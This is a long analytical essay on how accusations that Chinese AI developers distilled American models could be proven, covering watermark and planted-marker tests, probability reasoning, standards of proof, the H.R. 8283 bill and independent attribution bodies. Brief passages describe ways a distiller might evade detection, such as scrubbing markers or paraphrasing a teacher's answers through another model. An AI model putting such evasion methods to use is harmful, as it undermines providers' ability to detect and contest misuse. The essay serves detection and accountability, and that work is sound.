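A dispute in July 2025 depended on this choice of comparison. An anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Both companies had published their models' weights, so the group could compare them directly. It measured how widely certain weights varied in each layer of the two models, then compared the patterns across layers. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match, and HonestAGI argued that unrelated models did not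 match so closely.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model, though it acknowledged using some open-source code. Pangu's defenders said the same measurement gave correlations above 0.8 for models with no known connection. If so, a correlation of 0.927 is much less striking. Interpreting it would require knowing how often unrelated models score that high, ideally from hundreds of pairs chosen before anyone saw the results. An anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Pangu supported the accusation, but that was separate evidence and didn't validate the measurement.

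Anyone could check HonestAGI's accusation by downloading both models and repeating the calculation. But it was not an accusation of distillation. If Huawei had started with its own weights and trained on Qwen's answers, there would have been little reason to expect the two models' weights to match. For the same reason, a provenance test is a poor way to detect whether Moonshot trained a model on Claude's answers, because Moonshot never had Claude's weights.

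### Watermarks that survive training

Providers can make detection much easier by marking their answers in advance. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model is slightly more likely to choose a token from that list. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than the 25% expected by chance.

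A student model trained on enough of this text picks up a faint version of the same preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures of marked and unmarked answers and measured how small a share of marked answers they could detect. In each case below, a model that had not trained on marked text would produce a result as extreme as theirs less than once in 100,000 tests.

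| Access to the student | Does the provider know which answers the suspect collected? | Share of marked training text that was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Full, including token probabilities | Yes | 1% |
| Text only | Yes | 1% |
| Full, including token probabilities | No | 5% |
| Text only | No | 10% |

If Alder has correctly identified Birch's 300 accounts, it has a record of the answers Birch collected, so even 1% may be enough. If Birch also used accounts that Alder missed, or trained on only some of the answers, the test is weaker but can still work. The percentages refer to the final round of training. A million answers scattered through trillions of tokens of early training data would be much harder to detect.

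A tiny error probability is meaningless if the calculation behind it is wrong. A model can repeat marked phrases from the investigator's own questions, which looks like a learned preference. When Sander and colleagues failed to exclude these repetitions, their text-only test flagged models that had never seen marked text, with supposed odds of error below one in $10^{30}$. Once they excluded the repetitions, such models scored as they should. They also tried to remove the traces from a model trained on marked text by training it further on human writing. This raised the probability of such a result arising by chance from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still very strong evidence.

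Newer work tries to detect fainter traces. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test on 1,200 student models of 24 designs, using a watermark that is particularly hard to detect after training. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test caught 45% of the students, compared with 1.3% for an older method. In a separate experiment with four teachers, it caught 96–100% of the students at a looser limit of 5%. An investigator could use the looser limit to decide which companies to look at and the stricter one to support an accusation.

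Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a stand-in for the student to predict which wording would leave the clearest trace after training, then make the teacher more likely to use that wording. The method gave stronger detection than ordinary watermarks with little loss of quality, even when the researchers didn't know the student's design.

If Bessent's remark about watermarks in Chinese models referred to tests like these, the government may have good evidence. But a watermark shows only that marked text reached the student, and a company could have collected that text from a public website. Someone could even post marked answers where a rival's web crawler would find them, as a false flag.

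### Answers planted as markers

A provider can also plant markers in its answers to suspicious accounts. A marker is something a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance, such as an invented name for an obscure programming error. The provider keeps the list of markers secret and later asks the suspect model the same questions.

Google tried something similar on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in late 2010. It made its own search engine return unrelated web pages for about 100 nonsense terms, and its engineers searched for those terms using Microsoft's browser. Within weeks, Bing was showing the planted pages for seven to nine of the terms. Microsoft replied that it learned from the clicks of customers who had agreed to share their browsing data. The markers proved that Google's results had reached Bing, but the companies still disagreed about whether that was copying.

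A careful design makes the false positive rate easy to calculate. Suppose Alder invents 40 markers, sends out 20 at random and keeps the other 20 in a drawer. Birch's model later reproduces six, all of them from the 20 that Alder sent. If Birch had never trained on Alder's answers, the chance that all six would come from that half is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{6}}{\binom{40}{6}} = \frac{38{,}760}{3{,}838{,}380} \approx 0.01.$$

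The unsent markers protect Birch in case Alder's inventions were easier to guess than Alder thought. Alder could also publish a cryptographic hash of the list before Birch releases its model, to prove later that nobody had changed the list.

If Alder gives different markers to different accounts, it can also tell which account received a marker that turns up in Birch's model. That connects the access claim to the training claim, which a general watermark can't do. A reseller might still have sold the transcript to Birch, so the marker wouldn't prove that Birch controlled the account.

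The main drawback is that Alder has to put false information in its answers. An honest customer whose account looks suspicious could receive it too, so the markers need to be harmless. A distiller who checks answers against other sources may also discard the markers. If a model reproduces no markers, its developer could be innocent or could have cleaned its data well.

### How an innocent company can fail the test

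Companies train models on huge collections of web pages, and people have been posting chatbot answers online for years. Some public datasets consist of such answers or of people's conversations with chatbots. Companies also pay people to write training examples, and some of those people quietly use ChatGPT to do it. In each case, a model can come to answer like another model even if its developer never sent a request to the other model's provider.

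The traces can also pass through a third model. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a training method that takes all its examples from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, as that model's terms allow. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning. If that is true and version 3.8 inherited some of Claude's habits, a developer who followed the method could produce a model with traces of Claude without breaking anyone's terms. Someone who tested that model might correctly trace the habits to Claude but wrongly conclude that the developer took them from it.

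Rewriting may make the original teacher harder to identify. *TraceForge* suggests that teams worried about handling Claude's or OpenAI's answers could have Qwen write the answers instead. A distiller could similarly have Qwen paraphrase Claude's answers. Rawat and colleagues say they don't know whether their test would then identify the original teacher, the rewriter, both or neither.

These possibilities can change the meaning of a positive result dramatically. Suppose that, before testing, Alder thinks there is a 30% chance that Birch distilled its model. The test detects 90% of distilled models and falsely accuses 5% of the others. After a positive result, the probability is

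$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.27}{0.305} \approx 0.89.$$

Among 1,000 such cases, the test would catch 270 of the 300 distillers and falsely accuse 35 of the 700 innocent companies. Now suppose that so much of Alder's text is on the web that the test accuses 30% of innocent companies. It would still catch 270 distillers, but it would also accuse 210 innocent companies, and the probability would fall to

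$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.21} \approx 0.56.$$

The test and Birch's result are unchanged, but a strong case is now little better than a coin toss. Researchers who measure the false positive rate on clean laboratory models may therefore get a figure that is far too low for a model trained on today's web. They could get a more realistic figure by testing models whose developers used recent web data and let auditors confirm that they had not distilled Alder's model.

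Testing more models produces more false accusations. If investigators run a test with a 5% false positive rate on 20 innocent models, they should expect to accuse one. They need to report all 20 results, because readers who see only the positive one will think it is much stronger evidence than it is.

A negative result can also mislead. The strict test in *Watermark Basins* missed 55% of the distilled models. If Alder initially thought there was a 30% chance that the accused model was distilled, a negative result from a test with that miss rate would lower the probability only to about 19%.

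### Combining the model with the logs

Alder can get stronger evidence by combining a test of Birch's model with Alder's own logs. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is $0.9/0.05 = 18$ for the clean test and $0.9/0.3 = 3$ for the contaminated one.

Suppose that Alder's logs show thousands of variations on a few prompts, and that it would see this pattern in 60% of cases where the suspect had trained on the answers and 10% of cases where it hadn't. The logs then have a likelihood ratio of 6. Alder's initial 30% suspicion corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, it can multiply the odds by both ratios:

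$$\frac{3}{7} \times 3 \times 6 \approx 7.7,$$

which is a probability of about 0.89. Even with the contaminated test, Alder is as confident as it would have been with the clean test alone. With the clean test and the logs together, the probability rises to 0.98.

The multiplication works because the two kinds of evidence usually go wrong for different reasons. Alder might misread its logs because a reseller mixed several customers' requests, and Birch's model might have picked up Alder's habits from the web, but neither error would cause the other. Both would have to happen separately for the logs and the model's habits to point wrongly at Birch.

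One cause can produce both errors. Birch's engineers might use Alder's model every day to test and document their software, sending many similar requests. If Birch later trained a model on its own internal documents, that model would absorb some of the Alder model's writing. The logs would look like a distillation campaign and Birch's model would test positive, though nobody at Birch had set out to copy anything. Multiplying the ratios would then wrongly treat the two results as independent evidence, and Alder would be much too confident that Birch had distilled its model.

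## What standard of proof should a public accusation of distillation meet?

In December 2014 the FBI very probably had strong evidence that North Korea had attacked Sony, but it showed the public almost none of it. Other accusers have made public accusations on weak evidence, which is a different failing. A standard of proof is about how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts on a claim, and a duty to publish is about how much of it others must be able to see. Governments and lawyers have argued about both in cyber attribution, but few of the resulting rules fit a case in which one company accuses another.

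### Whether governments must publish their evidence

Several governments hold that international law does not require them to publish evidence when they accuse another state. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, took this position in a 2016 speech. The British attorney general did so in 2018, and France and the Netherlands in 2019. Egan accepted that a government must act reasonably when it gathers information and draws conclusions, and that it may face political pressure to show its evidence.

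However, government experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed in a 2015 UN report that accusations of wrongful acts by states "should be substantiated". They added that showing an operation came from a state's territory or equipment may not be enough. A later group of 25 experts repeated both points in a 2021 UN report. Neither report created a duty or defined "substantiated", so a government could claim to have met the standard by showing its evidence only to its own ministers.

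The UN language also covers only accusations against states. When Anthropic accuses Moonshot, both parties are companies, and no international rule requires Anthropic to publish anything. If a similar duty should apply to companies, the argument for it has to rest on the general reasons for substantiating accusations.

### Eichensehr's case for crosschecking

In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the law professor Kristen Eichensehr set out such reasons and proposed a more definite test. A government may decide for political reasons whether to accuse another state, but once it does, she argued, international law should require it to publish enough evidence for others to crosscheck or corroborate the accusation. She called the American, British, French and Dutch efforts to block such a rule shortsighted.

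She argued, in part, that security firms, universities and other governments often have their own evidence, but can compare it with an accusation only if the accusation contains some detail. She also argued that states cannot develop rules for conduct in cyberspace unless they know what other states are doing there.

Accusations can also have consequences that the accuser doesn't control. After the United States and its allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, insurers refused to cover hundreds of millions of dollars in damage to victims, citing exclusions for acts of war. A company that loses money because of an official accusation has a strong interest in whether the accusation is true.

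The crosschecking standard requires much less than the "complete chain of evidence" that China demanded after the Exchange accusation. Mandiant's report on APT1 would meet it for the claim that the operators were in Shanghai, because network owners could look for the report's indicators in their own records. The FBI's 2014 statement about Sony would not meet it. In the invented Alder case, the accusation would have to give another AI provider enough detail to search its own logs for the same accounts or grading instruction.

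The most common objection is that publishing evidence exposes sources. If Alder learned of Birch's plans from an engineer who still works there, almost any detail could identify the engineer. A government that reads Birch's internal messages could lose its access by quoting one. An accuser can often support the same conclusion with other evidence, as the FBI did in its 2018 complaint about the Sony attack, but that can take years, and some cases have no substitute for the secret source.

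AI companies also worry that distillers will learn from published evidence how to avoid detection. Alder can reduce this risk by describing only accounts it has already closed. But the signals Alder most wants to protect may be the ones that link the accounts to Birch. Partial publication therefore works better for showing that someone made the requests than for showing who did.

Customers' privacy is a harder constraint, because the logs may include requests from unrelated users of a proxy service or from Birch's own customers. Alder could protect these people by publishing only a hash of each forwarded prompt, a code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. Birch's customers could then hash their own saved prompts and look for matches. Anyone could identify a short prompt by hashing guesses, so Alder should publish hashes only of long ones. The hashes would match only if Birch had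 forwarded the text unchanged.

### How much proof each consequence requires

A decision-maker should demand more proof when a mistake would do more harm. Let $p$ be the probability that a company is guilty, $H$ the harm of penalising an innocent company and $M$ the harm of letting a guilty one off. A penalty does more good than harm on average when

$$p \times M > (1-p) \times H, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{H}{H+M}.$$

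If Alder thinks that leaving a distiller connected is four times as bad as closing an innocent customer's account, it can close an account when it is more than 20% confident that the customer is distilling. If wrongly naming Birch in public is four times as bad as failing to name it when it is guilty, Alder needs to be more than 80% confident. If wrongly imposing sanctions is nine times as bad as failing to sanction a guilty company, the government needs to be more than 90% confident.

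Alder earlier estimated a probability of 0.9 that Birch controlled the accounts and 0.72 that it both controlled them and trained on the answers. Alder could therefore name Birch as the operator of the accounts, but not yet as a distiller. The ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them. Alder is also badly placed to choose them, because it is harmed when a distiller goes free but Birch bears the harm of a false accusation.

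The legal tests in the United States do not follow this logic very closely.

| Consequence | Usual test | How the accused company can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | The provider's own terms | Complain to the provider |
| Naming a company | None in advance | Sue for defamation, with difficulty |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts" | Ask the officials who listed it to remove it |
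| Freezing assets | Substantial evidence, with courts deferring to the government | Ask for removal, or sue |
| Civil suit | More likely than not | Defend itself at trial |
| Criminal charge | Probable cause to charge, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Defend itself at trial |

Publicly naming a company has the weakest safeguard against false accusations. A prominent company that sues an American accuser for defamation would probably have to show that the accuser knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The company generally cannot sue the US government for libel.

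Yet a public accusation can help bring about every other penalty in the table. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. In its foreword, their chairmen wrote that federal investigations "have found" that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy American models' capabilities. The committees drew on the September advisory but presented its allegation as a finding. They also held classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may have seen better evidence, but readers cannot tell how much the finding depends on it. Their recommendations include penalizing those responsible.

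Being put on the Entity List can hurt a company more than losing a lawsuit, although the government needs less proof to do it. A listing must rest on "specific and articulable facts", a phrase also used in the American test for brief police stops on the street. Officials may list a company for what it has done, or because it poses a significant risk of acting against American security or foreign policy interests, and they do not have to show that it broke an export rule. The committee that runs the list can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

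Supporters of such a low threshold can argue that the list exists to prevent harm, and that refusing to sell someone a chip is less severe than sending them to prison. That is a reasonable argument for acting before a trial could finish. It is a weaker argument for announcing that the company is guilty of distillation, because officials could cite only its deceptive access to American models when they list it.

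*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military. The Edge Singapore reported that the House China committee wants Congress to have the Commerce Department consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and wants distillation cases referred for possible prosecution.

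What prosecutors must prove depends on the criminal charge. A hacking charge over false accounts requires evidence of access and of who was responsible. A charge of trade-secret theft also requires evidence of a trade secret. For economic espionage, Eichensehr notes, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The thief can have had that intent or knowledge even if no official knew of the theft.

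The great advantage of a civil suit is that a court can order the defendant to hand over its training records. Birch might refuse, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. An American judge could hold the refusal against Birch, but a judgment would be hard to enforce if Birch had no property outside China.

### What courts have required of official lists

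In January 2021 the US Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which barred Americans from investing in it. The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI, which have military uses, and on a government award its founder, Lei Jun, had received for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics".

Xiaomi sued, and in *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing that March, finding that the department probably lacked substantial evidence. Substantial evidence is a low standard, which the government can meet without showing that a claim is more likely than not. But hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award, and many makers of consumer electronics invest in 5G and AI, so the award and the investments were almost as probable for a company with no military ties as for one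 that had them. In May, the department agreed to drop the listing.

Companies do not usually win so clearly. In September 2025 another judge upheld the Defense Department's listing of the drone maker DJI, although he rejected several of the department's reasons. A company on the Entity List would find its listing even harder to challenge, because Congress exempted that list from the law under which Xiaomi sued.

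The European Union's highest court dealt with secret evidence in its 2013 *Kadi* judgment. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in 2001, after a UN committee listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The UN removed him from its list in 2012. The court ruled that at least one of the reasons for a freeze must have a "sufficiently solid factual basis", and that the authorities had to establish this themselves, so Kadi did not have to prove his innocence. It found that one reason was too vague for him to answer and that the authorities had produced no evidence to support the others against his denials.

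The judges accepted that security might justify withholding evidence from Kadi, but they still required the authorities to prove their case. The authorities could show secret material to the court alone. If they refused, the court had to decide using only the evidence it had. The judgment concerned an individual's rights under EU law and doesn't bind an American agency or company, but its approach is still useful for distillation accusations because it lets someone other than the accuser test secret evidence without making it public.

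### What H.R. 8283 would require

The U.S. House bill on distillation sets no comparable test. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283 as the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April. It would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, or had sold the false accounts used for them. The department would then publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add companies identified in later assessments to the Entity List, and the president could freeze the assets of any organisation the department identified.

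The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Lobby's page for the bill lists a 43 to 0 vote on the amended version. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that it would close a loophole that lets China avoid the need for restricted chips.

In June Huizenga offered the bill again in the U.S. House of Representatives, as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The amendment would have attached it to the annual defence bill and put the Commerce Department in charge of the list. The bill was not yet law on 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce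 it. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described another bill, which would have the government write guidance on distillation attacks.

As introduced, H.R. 8283 does not mention a probability, a confidence level or a standard of proof. It defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The extraction must also involve evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking a ban on training with the outputs. Officials may infer its purpose from the "totality of circumstances", including four kinds of clue:

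- the volume, pattern, coordination or timing of the requests
- a concentration on particular abilities
- coordinated use of several accounts
- a match between the requests and another model's development schedule

A provider can supply almost all of this from its own logs and public release dates. Officials could therefore list a company without any evidence from the accused model, and perhaps without showing that anyone trained on the answers. Suppose Birch's engineers used the 300 accounts only to fix bugs in the weeks before releasing a model. They would send many coding requests through coordinated accounts shortly before the release, so all four clues would be present even though Birch had distilled nothing.

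The bill would also make crosschecking difficult. Officials could not disclose an AI company's confidential information on the public list without its permission, so the accuser could keep its evidence secret while the government named the accused. The bill gives a listed company no right to see the evidence or contest it. If a company sued, a court would probably apply something like the lenient test in the Xiaomi case.

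Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each listing. She would also have it define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, because private terms of service vary and change often. Both amendments would help. With a summary, Birch would at least know what it had to answer, even if it couldn't see how few sources the listing relied on.

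### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

A government that blames China for what a Chinese company did needs more than proof against the company. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a study by two Chinese and two European lawyers, explains the usual distinction between publicly blaming a state (political attribution) and holding it legally responsible for an act (legal attribution). Only legal attribution can help justify countermeasures, responses that would otherwise break international law.

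Under these rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as the army unit that Mandiant named. A private company's conduct counts as the state's only in special cases, such as when the company depends completely on the state, exercises governmental powers that the law has given it, or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice applied a strict test of control in 1986. The United States had funded, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not hold it responsible for the rebels' own violations of the laws of war, because the United States had not had "effective control" of the operations in which those violations took place.

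If a ministry told Birch to collect Alder's answers, China could be responsible for the campaign. Under these rules, China would not be responsible for Birch's conduct if the ministry only knew about it, or if the state only gave Birch general support. The House committees point to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing behind leading Chinese developers, and write that these developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Such ties are a good reason to look for instructions, but they don't show that anyone gave them for a particular campaign. The September advisory's judgement that the government was likely aware is also well short of what the rules require.

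An accuser who proved that a government ordered the distillation would still have to identify an international obligation that the distillation broke. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. That pledge was political and not legally binding, and it is doubtful that distillation counts as theft of intellectual property.

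The United States can usually restrict a Chinese company under US law without holding China responsible. An official with good evidence against Moonshot therefore gains little legally by adding a weak claim about the Chinese government.

### A proposal for each of the five claims

No existing rule covers all five claims in a distillation accusation. The table below is a proposal that applies Eichensehr's idea of crosschecking to each one. A claim should also be more than 80% probable before anyone publicly names a company over it, and more than 90% probable before it supports sanctions. A claim's probability must account for any doubt about the other claims it depends on.

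| Claim | Evidence for naming | Further evidence for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Dated totals, the rule for counting them, and an example that others can look for | Another organisation, such as a cloud platform, confirms a sample from its own records |
| Actor | Two independent links to the company, described in enough detail to test, and reasons for rejecting a reseller or false flag | Someone independent examines the identifying records, and the company has a chance to answer |
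| Training | The pattern of requests, plus a sign from the model or the company, such as a planted marker | An independent tester reproduces the result, or documents or a witness from the company confirm it |
| Effect | A measurement, or an admission that the effect is unknown | The same measurement, independently checked, if the size of the benefit is a reason for the penalty |
| State | Evidence about officials themselves, and a clear statement of whether they knew, helped or gave orders | None for penalties on the company alone; instructions, direction or control if the aim is to hold the state responsible |

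An accuser needs to meet only the tests for the claims it makes. Alder could publish its evidence that Birch ran the accounts and add that it doesn't know whether Birch trained on the answers. That accusation would be serious, and easier to defend than "Birch stole our model".

None of the four main accusations of 2026 passes for every claim it contains:

- Anthropic's February report comes fairly close on access, but it lacks a counting rule, testable detail about its links to the companies and evidence of training beyond the requests.
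- Kratsios's post about Moonshot contains nothing that an outsider could check, so it passes for none of its claims.
- The September advisory describes methods of access in useful detail, but does not give enough support for its claims about particular companies, training, effect or the state.
- OpenAI's September report gives dates and separates a core cluster from other users, but offers no reasoning for the link to Moonshot.

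These judgments are based only on the published evidence. All four accusers may have more evidence, and Kratsios's claim about an internal platform at Moonshot would be hard to make without some source inside or close to the company.

### The case that this asks too much

A critic could fairly object that the table rewards concealment. Birch holds the best evidence of what it trained on, Chinese law helps it keep that evidence from foreign courts, and it can clean its data to remove markers. Alder may never be able to prove that Birch trained on its outputs, even if Birch did so extensively. Stricter rules would also bind only the accusers who chose to follow them, while an accused company could deny everything without publishing anything.

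Delay makes the problem worse because developers replace their models every few months, so a standard that takes a year to meet would protect only models no longer in use. Governments also have to act on uncertain intelligence in other areas. If officials thought there was a 70% chance that a company was extracting dangerous hacking skills, few people would want them to wait for 90%. The formula supports the critic here, since any probability above 50% is enough if letting a guilty company off would do as much harm as penalising an innocent one. The 90% threshold reflects a judgement that penalising an innocent company is much worse than letting a guilty one off, and that judgement may be wrong when the danger is grave.

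This objection is much weaker if the penalty is for fraudulent access, as Sokhansanj and Maldonado prefer, because the government would then need to show only that the access occurred and who was responsible. In an emergency, it could impose a restriction for a few months while it gathered more evidence. A short restriction does less harm to an innocent company, so under the formula it requires a lower probability of guilt.

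Sokhansanj goes further than the table in one respect, wanting the government to study how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities before it adopts stronger measures generally. That seems right for a new law that would affect every developer, but it would be too much to require before penalising one company for opening thousands of accounts under false names.

Urgency is a weaker excuse for naming a company on thin evidence, because Alder can close the accounts and warn other providers privately without announcing that Birch was responsible. The standard would do the most harm when a government has one excellent secret source who knows that a company trained on the answers, but no evidence it can publish. The government would then have to accuse the company of less than it believes to be true, or ask someone it trusts outside the government to examine the source's evidence in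 confidence.

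## Who could judge a disputed accusation independently?

No organisation settles disputes about distillation, so an accuser who wants an outsider to examine secret evidence has nobody obvious to ask. No organisation has final authority to attribute computer intrusions either, but companies and researchers have spent more than a decade designing one. Their plans are a useful starting point for distillation, although nobody has carried out the most ambitious of them.

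### Plans for an attribution body

In 2014 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed an international council that would decide which state was behind a cyber campaign and then settle the dispute between the states involved. In June 2016 Microsoft proposed an organization modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries' nuclear facilities. Experts from governments, companies and universities would examine major attacks and publish evidence about who was responsible. Microsoft then paid for the RAND study *Stateless Attribution*, according to the Internet Governance Project's *A Global Cyber-Attribution Organization* (2017).

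Davis and colleagues also proposed a permanent body, but without governments. Their Global Cyber Attribution Consortium would have 20 to 40 members, drawn from security firms, technology companies, universities and research institutes. Suggested members included CrowdStrike and Microsoft, but also Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei and ZTE.

Davis and colleagues excluded governments from the consortium partly because governments rely on intelligence they won't publish, which leaves everyone else doubting the result. Governments also make accusations for political purposes, and would try to steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own hacking. Governments could still volunteer information. Davis and colleagues conceded that some cases couldn't be solved without government intelligence, and wanted the consortium to announce when this happened.

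The victim of an attack would ask the consortium for an investigation, and votes from a minority of its members would be enough to accept the case. A team, usually of fewer than ten people, would examine the evidence under confidentiality agreements. Team members would analyse it separately before comparing results, so that firms wouldn't have to reveal their methods to competitors. Colleagues outside the team would look for flaws in the findings, and the parties would have a fixed period to respond before publication. The consortium would publish its confidence level and any dissenting opinions, but would not recommend punishments.

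Most of this would suit a distillation dispute, with two changes. First, the accused would have to cooperate too. The victim of an intrusion can give investigators much of the evidence, but Alder doesn't have Birch's training data. Second, the accused should also be able to ask for an examination. Moonshot, for example, might have wanted one after Kratsios accused it in a post on X.

Nobody has set up RAND's consortium. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promoted the company's idea again in 2017 as part of a "Digital Geneva Convention" that governments have not adopted. In 2019 Microsoft helped fund the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, which assists victims and studies attacks but does not act as a tribunal.

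Davis and colleagues did not resolve how to fund their proposed organization. They thought government funding was inappropriate, and worried that one charity or a few rich companies might have too much influence. The mixed membership they wanted has also become less realistic since the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024.

Academic networks are a more modest alternative. In 2018 the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace proposed that independent organisations review one another's attributions, and university researchers have suggested similar arrangements. Such a network needs no treaty, but it can't make an accuser submit anything for review, and academics rarely see the raw data.

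Governments have not filled the gap. All UN members endorsed norms for cyberspace in 2021, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* points out that agreement alone has not been enough. States that hack others have a reason to delay developing accountable ways to attribute attacks, but Banks argues in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* that international law will have little practical value here until states develop them.

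### The checks that already exist

In practice, outsiders check attributions piecemeal. Eichensehr's *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* describes advantages of this approach. Companies and researchers often publish faster and in more detail than governments, and a new central body would need a lot of time and money to become credible. If several groups examine the same attack, one is also more likely to notice another's mistake.

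The Sony case shows how such a check can strengthen a conclusion. In February 2016 the security firm Novetta and partners including Symantec, Kaspersky and Trend Micro published the report Operation Blockbuster. They connected the malware used against Sony to Lazarus, a group that had been attacking other targets for years, and concluded that insiders had not carried out the attack. They did not say that Lazarus worked for North Korea, so part of the FBI's claim remained unproven. But they gave the public technical evidence against the insider theory more than two years before prosecutors unsealed their complaint. Kaspersky's participation made the findings more credible, since a Russian company had little reason to help the FBI.

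A 2021 review by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, is a better model for testing a method. Amnesty International asked the group to check Amnesty's method for detecting Pegasus, a spying program sold by the Israeli company NSO. Amnesty supplied several phone backups without any information about the owners, and Citizen Lab confirmed infections in four of them. Citizen Lab wasn't neutral. It is best known for its own accusations, such as its 2016 report that the United Arab Emirates had spied on a human rights advocate, and it had spent years exposing NSO's customers. But not knowing whose phones it was checking made it harder for its opinions to influence the result.

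AI companies have not yet checked one another's accusations so openly. The think tank IAPS notes in *AI Distillation Attacks* that both Anthropic and OpenAI identified DeepSeek as a distiller. The two companies have separate logs, but neither has published a review of the other's evidence. It would be more convincing if Anthropic gave OpenAI the technical traces of a campaign without naming the suspect, and OpenAI reported whether its own logs pointed to the same company.

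Statements signed by several governments are another common check, but they work only if some signatories investigate for themselves. No ally signed the September advisory, but in it the NSA, CISA and FBI called for sharing information with allied nations, so another government could still test their conclusions and publish its own.

Checking is much easier when the evidence is public. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers published between 2024 and 2026. Reuters verified the papers and found about two dozen more cases linked to the military, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. Reuters' work greatly strengthened the finding that Chinese military researchers had trained models on American outputs, because the evidence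 came from the researchers' own publications. That finding is not evidence that Moonshot or Alibaba did the same.

Other publications look like independent checks but mostly repeat the accusers' figures. One is SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, released in October 2026. Its headline figures are at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude and roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Both are sums of numbers that Anthropic had published:

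| Anthropic's accusation | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| February, against three companies | 16 million | 24,000 |
| June, against Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 |
| Total | 44.8 million | 49,000 |

SCSP says that nobody has independently verified these counts. The counts are not further evidence that the exchanges took place or that the named companies were behind them, and they don't include the much larger totals that Anthropic published in September.

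SCSP is more useful on the effect of distillation. It charts an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that benchmark scores alone cannot separate Chinese companies' own progress from what they gained through distillation. The dates support this warning. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, almost two-thirds of SCSP's total, took place more than a year after the gap on the chart was narrowest, so they can't explain why it narrowed.

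The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee were less careful a month later. In their joint report, they stated as a finding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

### How an examination could work

Suppose Alder accuses Birch of distillation, Birch denies it, and both agree to an examination. They would first choose an examiner, identify the disputed version of Birch's model, and decide which test results would count as positive. They would also have to let the examiner publish the findings whatever they were, because otherwise the loser would try to suppress them.

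Alder then seals its logs by publishing a cryptographic hash of them with an independent timestamp. It can hash each of the two million requests separately, combine the hashes in pairs, and keep combining the results until one is left to publish. Alder can then prove that a particular request was in the logs by showing only that request and about 21 other hashes ($\log_2 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 21$), which keeps the other customers' requests private.

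A seal proves that the logs haven't changed since they were sealed, but not that they were true at the time. Alder could have invented them the day before. The logs would be much more convincing if Alder sealed all of them every night, because it would then have sealed most of the relevant ones before it had any reason to suspect Birch.

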